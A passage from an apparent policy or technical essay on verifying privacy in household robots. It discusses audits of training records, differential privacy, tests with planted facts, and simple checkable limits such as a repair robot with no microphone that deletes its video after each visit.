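A developer that controlled its whole training process could establish today that certain recordings were excluded from training if it gave an independent auditor complete records. If its robot were built on another company's model, it would also need that company's records. A client without access to these records could at best discover that the developer had lied.

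Differential privacy with a small *ε* for each household or person can guarantee non-retention within limits. Most developers could offer only the weaker statement that named tests, using a stated number of planted facts, recovered nothing. That statement is still useful, and a developer that releases its weights should publish it.

No developer can yet show that a general-purpose robot will handle everything it sees appropriately, and existing tests give good reason to doubt that it will. Specific limits on what a robot records, keeps and sends are much easier to check. An engineer can verify that the repair robot has no microphone, deletes its video after each visit, and can send its firm only a form with fields for the pipe, the fault and the parts. None of these checks requires testing how well the model applies privacy norms.
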